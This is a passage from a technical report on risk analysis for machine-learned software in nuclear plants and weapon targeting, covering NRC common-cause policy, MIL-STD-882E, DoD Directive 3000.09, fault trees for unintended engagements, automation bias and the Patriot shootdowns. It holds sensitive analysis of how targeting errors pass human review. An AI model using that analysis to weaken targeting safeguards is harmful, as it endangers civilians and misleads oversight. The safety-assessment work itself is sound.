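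Regulators have good reason to be cautious about such numbers. Zhang and colleagues describe their software figures as rough estimates for programs with very little test or service data. Plant records often omit how many times a digital device had to act, so analysts cannot calculate its failure rate as they would for a pump. The method is even harder to apply to a neural network, because a team that makes no mistakes will still produce a network with errors.

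### The US policy on common-cause failure

The NRC's policy on digital systems avoids relying on a software failure rate. It dates from 1993. In 2022 the agency's staff asked to expand it so that applicants could use risk calculations, in some cases to justify having no diverse automatic backup (Dorman (2022), in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, makes the request). The Commission agreed in 2023, with changes. The NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* has four points:

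1. The applicant must assess whether the plant has enough layers of defence, and enough diversity between them, to cope with common-cause failures in the digital system.
2. The applicant must analyse each such failure, using realistic accident calculations, a risk assessment or both.
3. The applicant must show that the failure is reasonably prevented or mitigated, or adds little risk. Otherwise the plant must have a diverse means of doing the same job or another job that protects the plant.
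4. The control room must have separate, diverse displays and manual controls for the most important safety functions, unless the applicant proposes something equally safe.

The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) tells reviewers how to apply these points. A diverse means can be an existing system, a new one, or operator action if there is enough time. If the diversity is inside the digital system, its diverse portions must not share a power supply, memory or engineering tools whose failure could disable the safety function. The NRC has a method for scoring diversity, but warns reviewers not to accept a score as the only justification, because nobody has benchmarked it.

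Applicants can also rule out a common-cause failure by testing, but the tests must cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the logic. Such exhaustive testing is feasible only for very simple devices. A neural network that reads ten sensors, each with 4,096 possible values, has about 10³⁶ combinations of inputs, not counting the sequences in which they could occur.

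The risk calculation is more promising for a learned component. In the simplest version, the analyst assumes that the common-cause failure is certain and calculates how much more often the core would be damaged. The NRC treats the failure as not risk significant if the frequency of core damage rises by less than 10⁻⁶ per year and the frequency of large early releases of radioactivity rises by less than 10⁻⁷ per year. If a plant needs its trip system once a year and that system always fails, the remaining protections must prevent core damage in all but fewer than one in a million of those events. The applicant doesn't need to know the network's error rate, but a low error rate doesn't improve the result.

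An applicant may assume a probability below one, with a technical justification. Reviewers also consider unwanted actions, such as a controller starting a pump or moving a control rod when it should not. This matters for a neural network because a backup that acts only when the network gives no command would not stop it from giving a wrong one.

### Experiments with learned control

Researchers have mostly tested learned reactor control in simulation. *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (Lin, Athe and colleagues, 2020) uses neural networks to diagnose a loss of coolant flow, predict fuel temperature and help choose a response in a model of EBR-II, an experimental sodium-cooled reactor. Zhang and colleagues mention a proposal to analyse the software risks of such systems with the Idaho process. That analysis would at least identify where a wrong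 diagnosis could defeat several protections. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) uses reinforcement learning for supervisory control that accounts for the equipment's condition.

*Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) describes a model that chose control actions to bring a simulated reactor to a target power. A run counted as a severe failure if the final power was more than 10 per cent off. After training on 100,000 scenarios, the model had no severe failures, which the paper calls a "complete elimination of catastrophic tail risk".

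That description is too strong. By the failure-free rule, even 100,000 independent test runs without a failure would support a failure probability no lower than 3 × 10⁻⁵, and only for scenarios drawn from the same distribution as the tests. Missing a power target is also different from damaging the core, so an analyst would still have to work out which misses could start an accident sequence and whether the trip system would stop it.

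*Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) reports that engineers at Purdue University adjusted the power of a real research reactor remotely and automatically in September 2026, a first in the United States. Conventional code can follow a power target without machine learning, so the test is not evidence that a learned controller is safe.

### What the regulators ask for

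In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). It sets out principles and is not formal guidance. It sorts uses of AI by how much a failure would matter and how much the system does without a person:

| | A person can check the output first | Little or no time to check |
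|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little effect on safety** | Region 1: most flexibility | Region 2: needs more upkeep and change control |
| **Failure could seriously affect safety** | Region 3: help with designing or maintaining safety systems | Region 4: control and protection algorithms |

In region 4, either the AI must work properly or a more robust system must limit the harm when it fails. The regulators favour the second option, using the simplest technology that is adequate. For example, conventional equipment could restrict a network's outputs to a range in which every value is safe. The regulators expect developers to start from existing nuclear standards, identify the gaps and explain how they will address them.

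The regulators also say that nobody can yet calculate how likely an AI component is to fail, and that testing alone cannot give significant assurance for most AI systems. This is more pessimistic than the work in aviation. Pai's method does give a failure probability for a defined task and operating domain, though the estimate is only as good as the test data, and testing can support modest failure-probability targets. But the regulators' position is reasonable for the low failure probabilities that a reactor trip system needs.

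One of their examples shows how software with no safety role can still raise the risk in a way that an analyst who examined only the safety systems would miss. Suppose an AI system analyses maintenance records for the turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then has more unexpected shutdowns, which cause more reactor trips and more demands on the safety systems. In the model used by Zhang and colleagues, doubling the frequency of ordinary disturbances would double the core damage frequency from those disturbances, from 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year.

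Regulators have since taken only preparatory steps. The NRC arranged a sixth public AI workshop for 2025, with sessions on its strategic plan and its own use of AI (NRC). On its website, it still presents the 2024 paper as the product of its work with Canada and the UK (NRC). The three regulators had warned that agreed standards for nuclear AI were unlikely soon.

### What plants use now

Plants have adopted learned software quickly for office work. Operators of nearly all 94 American reactors had the chance to bring AI into their work this year, and most did, according to an IEEE Spectrum report quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). Much of this work is searching and drafting documents. NIVA, an assistant from Atomic Canyon, helps staff find records from across the industry. The company installed a document system at California's Diablo Canyon plant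 in 2024, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*.

Nuclear News' *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* describes ThermalLimits.ai, which forecasts how close the fuel in boiling water reactors will come to its thermal limits. Its developers worked with the operators Constellation and Southern Nuclear. A wrong forecast could lead engineers to plan on more margin than the fuel will have, but the plant still monitors the actual margin during operation.

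None of these products performs a safety function, such as tripping the reactor or starting emergency cooling. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, does not expect AI to make operating decisions even in the long term, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026). A document assistant can still contribute to an accident if it returns an outdated procedure and nobody checks it. The three regulators warn that people may stop checking a system that is usually right, so analysts should not assume a human reviewer will catch every error.

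### What other industries could borrow

Nuclear analysts routinely report how uncertain a probability is. They give each basic event a range, often described by an error factor, the ratio of its 95th percentile to its median. A computer then samples from all the ranges thousands of times to produce a range for core damage. If two events under an AND gate each have an error factor of 5, and their uncertainties are independent and follow the usual lognormal distribution, the product of their probabilities has an error factor of 5^√2, or about 10. The error factor rises to 25 if both estimates depend on the same doubtful evidence.

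Giving failure rates as ranges would be useful for learned components. If developers test two networks in the same simulator and its images are too easy, both measured failure rates will be too low. A range that treats the two errors as linked would show this possibility, which a single figure hides. But a range covers only the uncertainties that analysts think of, which was the trouble with the Reactor Safety Study.

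The NRC's treatment of diversity is also stricter than aviation's. Aircraft makers usually leave errors in conventional code out of the fault tree and rely on development assurance to control them. The NRC requires applicants to assume that the same fault has disabled every copy of the software, then show what would still protect the plant. Carmakers and aircraft makers could apply the same test to a neural network before arguing over its error rate, although many of them would have no second system to rely on.

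Machine-learned software is also harder to analyse in a road vehicle than in a nuclear plant, because nobody can describe every scene on a road with a set of measurements. A reactor's condition depends largely on quantities that instruments can measure, such as pressure, temperature, coolant flow and neutron flux, and physics limits how fast these can change. Engineers can therefore write rules for a conventional monitor, and might be able to prove properties of a small network over the whole range of readings, as Katz and colleagues did for aircraft collision avoidance.

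A reactor has no perfectly safe state to fall back on, because its fuel still produces about 6 per cent of its full-power heat immediately after shutdown, and the plant must keep removing heat for days. At Three Mile Island, steam elsewhere in the system raised the water level reading, and the operators wrongly concluded that the reactor had enough water. A neural network trained only on normal operation could have made the same mistake. Serious accidents are too rare to supply training data, so developers have to simulate them, and any accident sequence missing from the risk assessment may be missing from the simulations too.

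## Analysing targeting software in weapons

A weapon is meant to destroy its target, so the hazard in its targeting software is harm to the wrong people or things. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the main US policy on such software, calls this an unintended engagement. It defines the term as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The definition includes harm to bystanders beyond what the law of war and the commander's intent allow.

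Suppose a drone searches an area for mobile missile launchers. A neural network, called the recogniser here, examines each object in the camera's view and nominates those it classifies as launchers. In one version of the system, an operator must approve each nomination before the drone attacks. In the other version, the drone attacks without approval.

### Rigour in place of a failure rate

Under *MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's 2012 standard for system safety, engineers assess most hazards by combining the severity of a possible accident with its probability. For software they replace the probability because, according to a passage from the standard quoted by the software testing company LDRA, software reliability cannot be estimated in the same way as hardware reliability.

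The replacement is a software control category from 1 to 5, which describes how directly the software acts on dangerous hardware. Tran, Tran and Tran (2022), in *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems*, call this a unique feature of the standard. Engineers look up the category and the severity in a matrix to find a software criticality index. The index sets the level of rigour, which is the minimum analysis and testing the developers must do. The table shows the result for catastrophic hazards, which in this standard include any that could kill someone.

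| Category | How the software acts | A recogniser that would fit | Index | Work required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, autonomous | It controls dangerous hardware, and nothing can intervene in time | The drone attacks by itself | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, with in-depth safety tests |
| 2, semi-autonomous | It controls the hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard to act | The drone attacks unless an operator stops it | 1 | The same |
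| 3, redundant fault tolerant | Someone or something else must complete its command, and there are several independent safeguards | The operator approves each attack and has other ways to check the target | 2 | The same, without the code analysis |
| 4, influential | It supplies safety-related information, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident | The recogniser marks areas for analysts to study later | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture, with in-depth safety tests |
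| 5, no safety impact | It has no role in safety | None | 5 | No safety-specific work |

Less severe hazards need less work. If the worst outcome were an injury that made someone miss a day of work, even category 1 software would have an index of only 3.

Human approval alone does not put the recogniser in category 3, which also requires independent safeguards against each hazardous condition. An operator who sees only the recogniser's image and label has no independent information, so a cautious analyst would leave such a system in category 2.

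The choice between index 1 and index 2 makes less difference for a neural network than for conventional code. Index 2 does not require the code analysis that index 1 does, but a network's code reveals little about what it will recognise. At either index, a team could complete every task without learning how often the recogniser mistakes a lorry for a launcher. If the team leaves index 1 tasks incomplete, it must record the software's contribution to the system's risk as high. Analysts who include software in a weapon's fault tree typically set its failure probability to 1 unless they have evidence for a lower value. Setting it to 1 is safe, but a better recogniser then leaves the calculated result unchanged.

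The category can also change without any change to the software. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. If a military unit could remove that step by changing a setting or a procedure, the analyst should grade the software for the most autonomous mode available.

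The Pentagon has been reviewing MIL-STD-882E since 2021. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, report that a working group found 62 gaps in the standard and was considering whether to revise it as MIL-STD-882F, cancel it or adopt a civilian standard. The only change so far came in September 2023, when the Pentagon added objectives for reducing civilian harm. A standards catalogue still listed that version, the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), as current in June 2026. According to DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI Enabled Mission Software Applications*, the safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command has said that its techniques and criteria for assessing risk need adapting.

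### Directive 3000.09

The directive applies to weapons that select or engage targets with some autonomy, whether or not they use machine learning. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. The design of both must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. This does not require a person to approve each attack, and US policy does not prohibit fully autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out.

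The directive requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or request input from an operator. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and show that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct it. After the weapon enters service, its owners must monitor the system and its surroundings for changes that require more tests.

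Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review if the military need is urgent. Several types are exempt, including supervised systems that defend a base or ship from incoming missiles.

The directive sets no failure budget. It calls for "sufficient confidence" and for reliability suited to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. It also defines minimizing failures as reducing them to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission, since a weapon that never fired would have no unintended engagements. One official is responsible for research priorities that include setting minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Programme managers and reviewers therefore have to decide what is acceptable for each weapon, and outsiders usually cannot see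 their decisions.

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and annual reviews. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the update is meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command and operational authorities. The memorandum also calls for AI that is reliable and controllable, and for contracts that prevent suppliers from disabling critical systems without federal approval.

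The deadline passed on 3 September, and no updated directive appears to have been published by early December. The Pentagon must tell the congressional defence committees about changes within 30 days but need not do so publicly, so it is unclear whether the update is late or just unpublished. The 2023 text remains the best available guide. Congress is also working on its own rules, which a Senate panel had approved by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

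CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. This change would matter for a recogniser at a headquarters, which could supply targets to many weapons without being part of any of them.

NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office questioned officials from ten of more than 300 military AI projects, some at an early stage. Six had identified risks in operational use, four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously in use. The sample is small and the principles are only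 advice, but the directive also includes monitoring for any project that is a weapon.

Britain relies more on safety cases. Its Defence Standard 00-056 requires contractors to argue that risks are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that reducing them further would take effort grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The Ministry of Defence added rules for dependable AI in 2024 in its policy JSP 936, and the government says that weapons that select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". These documents do not set an error rate for recognisers either, but a contractor would struggle to argue that the risk from the launcher recogniser is tolerable without giving one. A reviewer could then ask for the evidence behind that rate.

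### When real targets are rare

An error rate can look good in a test and still produce mostly wrong nominations. Suppose the drone examines 10,000 objects, of which ten are launchers. The recogniser detects 95 per cent of launchers and wrongly nominates 1 per cent of everything else. On average it nominates 9.5 real launchers and 0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 100 other objects. Only about 9 per cent of its nominations are correct:

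share correct = (true nominations) / (all nominations) = 9.5 / (9.5 + 99.9) ≈ 0.087

Bayes' theorem gives the same answer. The recogniser classifies 99 per cent of the objects correctly, but this figure is almost meaningless here, because a recogniser that never nominated anything would score 99.9 per cent.

| Objects examined | Real launchers | False alarm rate | True nominations | False nominations | Share correct |
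|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 1% | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 9.5 | 0.5 | 95% |
| 100 | 10 | 1% | 9.5 | 0.9 | 91% |

To make 95 per cent of nominations correct in the wide search, developers would have to reduce the false alarm rate by a factor of 200, to one in 20,000. To demonstrate that rate under the failure-free rule, testers would need to show the recogniser 60,000 ordinary objects without a false alarm. Raising the recogniser's threshold for a nomination would reduce false alarms, but it would also cause the recogniser to miss more launchers.

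The last row shows that narrowing the search is an easier remedy. If other intelligence reduces it to 100 objects that include all ten launchers, the original recogniser is right 91 per cent of the time. The same recogniser could therefore be acceptable over a missile base but dangerous over a motorway, so a test score cannot establish that it is accurate enough for a weapon unless the commander also says where and how it will be used.

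### A fault tree for unintended engagement

The next step is to work out how many false nominations would lead to an attack. The top event in the tree below is an unintended engagement during a search of the 10,000 objects. The numbers of nominations and arriving civilians are averages per search, and the other inputs are probabilities. The recogniser's figure comes from the example above, and the rest are invented.

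```
Unintended engagement (top event)                      about 5.8 per search
└── OR
    ├── Drone attacks a wrongly nominated object       5.5
    │   └── AND
    │       ├── System nominates a wrong object        110
    │       │   └── OR
    │       │       ├── Recogniser misidentifies it    100
    │       │       └── Target data are stale or wrong 10
    │       ├── Operator approves the nomination       0.1
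    │       └── Nobody aborts the attack in time       0.5
    └── Civilians are hit beside a real launcher       0.25
        └── AND
            ├── Civilians arrive after approval        0.5
            └── Nobody aborts the attack in time       0.5
```

Even when an operator rejects 90 per cent of wrong nominations, the drone makes nearly six unintended attacks while looking for ten launchers. If it did not need the operator's approval, it would make about 55.

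Multiplying at the AND gate assumes that the recogniser, the operator and the abort decision fail independently. That assumption is hard to defend for the data branch. A database might, for example, list a civilian building as a launcher depot. If the operator and the person who could abort the attack both check the target against that database, neither will find the mistake. All ten of these nominations will then lead to attacks, and the total rises to about 15 per search. Wrong data account for two-thirds of these attacks, although the recogniser makes ten times as many mistakes.

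Targeting errors have passed review without any learned software involved. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA mistook the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. The CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress that the method of locating the target was badly flawed, that the databases used for checking did not contain the embassy's correct location, and that no review caught either mistake. Several people had examined the target, but they did not have independent information.

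Data can also go out of date while the drone is in the air. Just Security gives the example of a commander who approves an attack on a particular formation of tanks that aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time a swarm of drones arrives, the tanks have scattered. The directive does not say how narrowly an operator must define a target group, so it is unclear whether the swarm may then search for individual tanks. The analyst should set a time after which an approval expires, or treat every later attack as unapproved.

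Aborting an attack usually requires a working radio link. The Congressional Research Service notes that autonomous weapons are expected to be useful where an enemy has disrupted communications, but nobody can send an abort command there. Setting the probability of a failed abort to 1 and removing the operator's approval gives about 110 unintended engagements in the same search. The designer could instead make the drone break off its attack whenever it loses the link, but it would then lose much of its military advantage.

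Some protections do not depend on recognising the target. A runtime monitor written in conventional code can stop the drone from attacking outside a set area or after a set time. Engineers can verify such limits to a high standard if the drone can determine its position. These limits reduce the damage a bad recogniser can do, but they cannot prevent an attack on the wrong lorry inside the permitted area.

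### How well people catch the software's errors

The 0.1 in the tree is correct only if operators reject nine out of ten false nominations. Experiments suggest this rate could be optimistic, because people who work with an automated aid tend to accept its advice too readily and overlook problems it does not report (automation bias).

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 1999 with students who monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit. When an automated aid did not flag an event, students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although reliable instruments contradicted it. If the drone's operator approved 65 per cent of false nominations, misidentification would cause 100 × 0.65 × 0.5 ≈ 33 unintended engagements per search, instead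 of five.

An error rate measured on students in a laboratory should not go straight into a fault tree, because students are not trained operators. In a later experiment, published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a person or an algorithm. Over-reliance was greatest among people with a little knowledge of AI and lower among those with more. Training may therefore help, but the error rate used for a particular weapon has to come from its own operators.

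Improving the recogniser can make the operator worse at catching its errors. In a 2005 visual search experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people missed 7 per cent of the objects they were looking for when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. An operator who sees one false nomination a week may be less likely to catch it than one who sees ten an hour. An analyst who lowers the recogniser's failure probability in the fault tree should therefore measure the operator's again.

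Time pressure has a similar effect. In 2024, +972 Magazine and The Guardian published accounts by six Israeli intelligence officers of a system called Lavender, which they said marked people as suspected militants. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. At 20 seconds each, an operator could process all 109 nominations from the recogniser in the base-rate example in about 36 minutes, but would have little time to consult any other source. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not ensure control when AI shortens the time available to intervene.

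Testers can measure how often operators approve false nominations by planting known ones among the recogniser's own during exercises. Airport security managers similarly insert images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans of bags. For at least 95 per cent of approved attacks in the example to be on real launchers, the operator could approve no more than about one in 200 false nominations. By the failure-free rule, showing this requires the operator to reject all of 600 planted nominations. These must also resemble the recogniser's real errors, because an operator who easily rejects a picture of a bus may still approve a lorry that looks like a launcher.

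### The Patriot shootdowns

The best-documented test of human approval in combat came during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and involved Patriot, an American air defence system. Patriot detects and classifies aircraft and missiles, and can engage them with little human input. The incidents in Iraq show how operators behave when software gives them a wrong answer, but they provide no evidence about neural networks because Patriot's classification rules were conventional code.

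On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The RAF's board of inquiry found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because of how it was flying. The rules for recognising such missiles covered many types from around the world, and the board said they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so its crew had little contact with anyone who could have corrected the mistake. The crew had about a minute to decide and thought they were defending themselves.

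On 2 April, the Patriot system misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Patriot missiles shot down the aircraft and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

Both incidents follow the left-hand path of the fault tree, from misidentification through approval to a failed abort. A tree drawn before the war might have counted the software's rules, the identification signal, the crew and the headquarters as four separate protections. In the Tornado case, all four failed together. The crew had no good source of information apart from the system whose answer they were supposed to check.

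In a 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the system operated largely automatically and that crews had been trained to trust the software. It recommended more operator involvement. The board also made a version of the base-rate argument. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties within reach of some 60 Patriot units, which gave millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very improbable error could be expected to happen.

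Patriot units engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so two of the eleven engagements, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. The system still did its main job well, and a crew that took five minutes to confirm each target could have let a missile through. An analyst therefore needs a second tree with "real missile not engaged" at the top, because almost any change that makes approval stricter will make that event more likely while making attacks on friendly aircraft less likely.

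A system used in this way would probably be exempt from the directive's senior review, because it defends a base against missiles under an operator's supervision. The exemption is understandable, since such systems have a narrow task and have been in use for a long time. But the incidents show that supervision alone does not make the task safe. The exemption therefore makes the programme's ordinary testing more important.

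### Enemies, law and missing records

The two terms of Pai's formula are P(x), how often each input occurs, and w(x), whether the network gets it wrong. Both are harder to determine for targeting software than for an airport sign detector.

An enemy can change P(x) on purpose. Paul Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* describes a Pentagon research agency's test of a robot designed to detect people. Engineers trained it for six days with Marines walking around, then asked eight Marines to approach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree, and the robot detected none of them. These inputs were very unlikely to appear in training but became certain once the Marines had a reason to produce them. An enemy can also use adversarial patterns designed to defeat several networks at once.

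Countermeasures can endanger civilians even when they are meant only to hide soldiers. Suppose the enemy disguises its launchers as lorries. Developers retrain the recogniser on the disguised launchers, and it starts to nominate more real lorries. If the false alarm rate rises from 1 to 2 per cent, the search produces about 200 false nominations, most of them perhaps civilian vehicles. If the developers reported only the detection rate, the retraining would look like an improvement.

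For similar reasons, nobody can fix the operating domain in advance. A developer can restrict an airport sign detector to listed airports and remove any whose signs have changed, but a military unit may have to fight somewhere it did not expect, in smoke, with damaged sensors, against equipment that nobody has photographed. The directive requires commanders to use weapons consistently with their design and testing, but no one can list every battlefield condition to test.

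The other term, w(x), is hard to define because the right answer may not be in the image. Under the law of war, an attack can be unlawful even if the recogniser has labelled the target correctly. Soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight are protected. Attacking a launcher is normally lawful, but not if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. That advantage depends on the commander's plans, which a camera cannot record. A test set can therefore have a correct label for "launcher", but not for "lawful to attack at this moment". The analyst should give unlawful attacks on correctly identified targets their own branch of the fault tree, and assign the decision to attack to a person who has the necessary information.

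Evidence from use is also scarce. After an attack, the unit may not be able to inspect the site, records of what it believed it hit may be secret, and it will rarely learn about the launchers it missed. Because the records omit many errors, analysts cannot use them to count rare hazard types as they could with records from a fleet of robotaxis. Even a public count of civilian deaths would not give the recogniser's error rate unless investigators also knew which targets the recogniser had nominated.

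In 2024, Bloomberg reported one of the few published comparisons of soldiers and targeting software, from exercises by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps with Maven, the Pentagon's main image recognition programme. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven managed about 60 per cent, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Today's software may be much better. The figures also exclude how often Maven mistook something else for a tank, which matters most for unintended engagements.

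### The dispute over reliability

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that the weapons should be compared fairly with people, who also make terrible mistakes. In 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's combat system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers because they do not act from fear or anger or have to protect themselves. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government also argued that automated target identification can help weapons strike "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage".

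Defence officials also stress the danger of delay. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to NPR. The Pentagon has since begun to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to reach initial capability by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). If an enemy's weapons react faster than people can, a slow approval process could lead to the deaths of soldiers and the civilians they protect. This is a serious argument for accepting some risk of error, but someone still has to estimate that risk before weighing it against the danger of delay.

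The International Committee of the Red Cross is more concerned with predictability than with average accuracy. In 2021 it called for bans on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on using autonomous weapons against people. It would allow other autonomous weapons if their targets, duration, area and scale of use were limited and a person could intervene. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations want to ban lethal autonomous weapons altogether, according to the Congressional Research Service. Fault tree analysis cannot answer the objection, held by many critics, that a machine should never decide to kill a person, however reliable it is.

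Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability. In its dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026, the company refused to let the military use Claude in such weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the most capable AI systems were not yet reliable enough for the task and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defence and said that Anthropic had offered to help with research to make them more reliable.

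Amodei did not give a failure rate for Claude or define an acceptable one, and the Pentagon has not published a threshold either. The two sides also disagreed about who should decide. A supplier knows more about a model's weaknesses, but the armed forces know more about the mission, the other safeguards and the consequences of not acting. An analyst needs both kinds of information to complete the fault tree.

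Better evidence could settle part of the disagreement. Independent investigators could identify the objects in a set of recorded scenes, and researchers could then show those scenes to trained operators, to the software, and to operators using the software. All three would need the same information and time. Real targets would have to be as rare as they are in operations, and some scenes would need to include an opponent trying to deceive both the people and the software. The results would show whether the software makes fewer mistakes than people in those conditions, and whether human approval removes the mistakes that remain. Waymo can make a similar comparison for its cars because human drivers' crashes are recorded and the roads are open to everyone, but no military has published one for its targeting software.

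## Keeping the analysis valid after approval

An approval covers one version of a system in a stated operating domain, and both soon change. Airports repaint signs, new kinds of vehicle appear on the roads, and developers retrain their networks. Pai's formula for a network's failure probability, the sum of P(x) · w(x), helps show which parts of the analysis a change invalidates. If the model is frozen and its surroundings drift, only P, the frequency of each input, changes. If developers release a retrained model, w changes because the network gets different inputs wrong. If the model keeps learning in use, both change, and w may differ from one day to the next.

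| Part of the analysis | The surroundings change | Developers retrain the model |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard list | May lack new objects and situations | May lack new errors and new interactions with other software |
| Structure of the fault tree | Stands, apart from branches for new hazards | Stands if the model's inputs, outputs and role are the same |
| Model's failure probability | Analysts must recalculate it with the new frequencies | Needs new evidence |
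| Failures shared with another component | May become more frequent | Testers must measure them again |
| Monitor's catch rate | May fall if the monitor's own sensor is affected | Stands if engineers proved it for every possible output, but not if they measured it on the old model's errors |
| Hardware failure rates | Stand unless conditions are harsher | Stand |

### A frozen model in changing surroundings

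If the original tests recorded results by condition, analysts can often correct the estimate without testing again. The pedestrian detector missed one person in 10,000 in dry weather and one in 100 in heavy rain. With 5 per cent of encounters in heavy rain, its average miss rate was about 6 × 10⁻⁴. If that share doubles to 10 per cent, the average rises to 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 1.1 × 10⁻³, although the network is the same. Analysts cannot make this correction for a new kind of scooter, because nobody has measured how often the network misses people riding one.

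Old test results keep some of their value if the new conditions are probably no harder. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* gives the example of a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, where the share of adverse scenarios falls from 14 to 9 per cent. The assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no harder than winter. On that basis, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace about 120 summer ones. The argument does not work in reverse, so a summer without failures would not give the same support for the following winter.

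### Why engineers cannot trace a retraining

When programmers change conventional software, they do a change-impact analysis. They compare the old and new versions, trace which functions and requirements depend on the changed lines, and rerun the tests for those. If only the code that formats a warning message has changed, they may not need to test the braking again.

This fails for a neural network because the network uses the same parameters for many different inputs. For example, a simple detector might score each object as 1.0 × redness + 0.5 × roundness and report a sign if the score is above 1. A red lamp with redness 0.6 and roundness 0.9 scores 1.05, which is a false alarm. Training on the lamp lowers the weights to 0.94 and 0.41, so the lamp now scores 0.93 and no longer triggers a false alarm. But the score of a faded sign with redness 0.55 and roundness 1.0, which was not in the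 new training data, also falls from 1.05 to 0.93, so the detector now misses it.

In a real network, a small training step on one image, x′, changes the output for any other image, x, by approximately

Δf(x) ≈ −η ∇f(x) · ∇L(x′)

Here η is the step size, L is the loss on the training image, and each ∇ is a list of how sensitive a quantity is to each parameter. The output for x changes whenever the two lists overlap, which can happen even if the images look nothing alike to a person. A change-impact analysis would therefore mark every input as affected.

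Designers can limit the effect by keeping the old network and sending only certain inputs to the new one. The old evidence then still applies to the other inputs, as long as conventional code decides which network to use.

### Updates that made models worse

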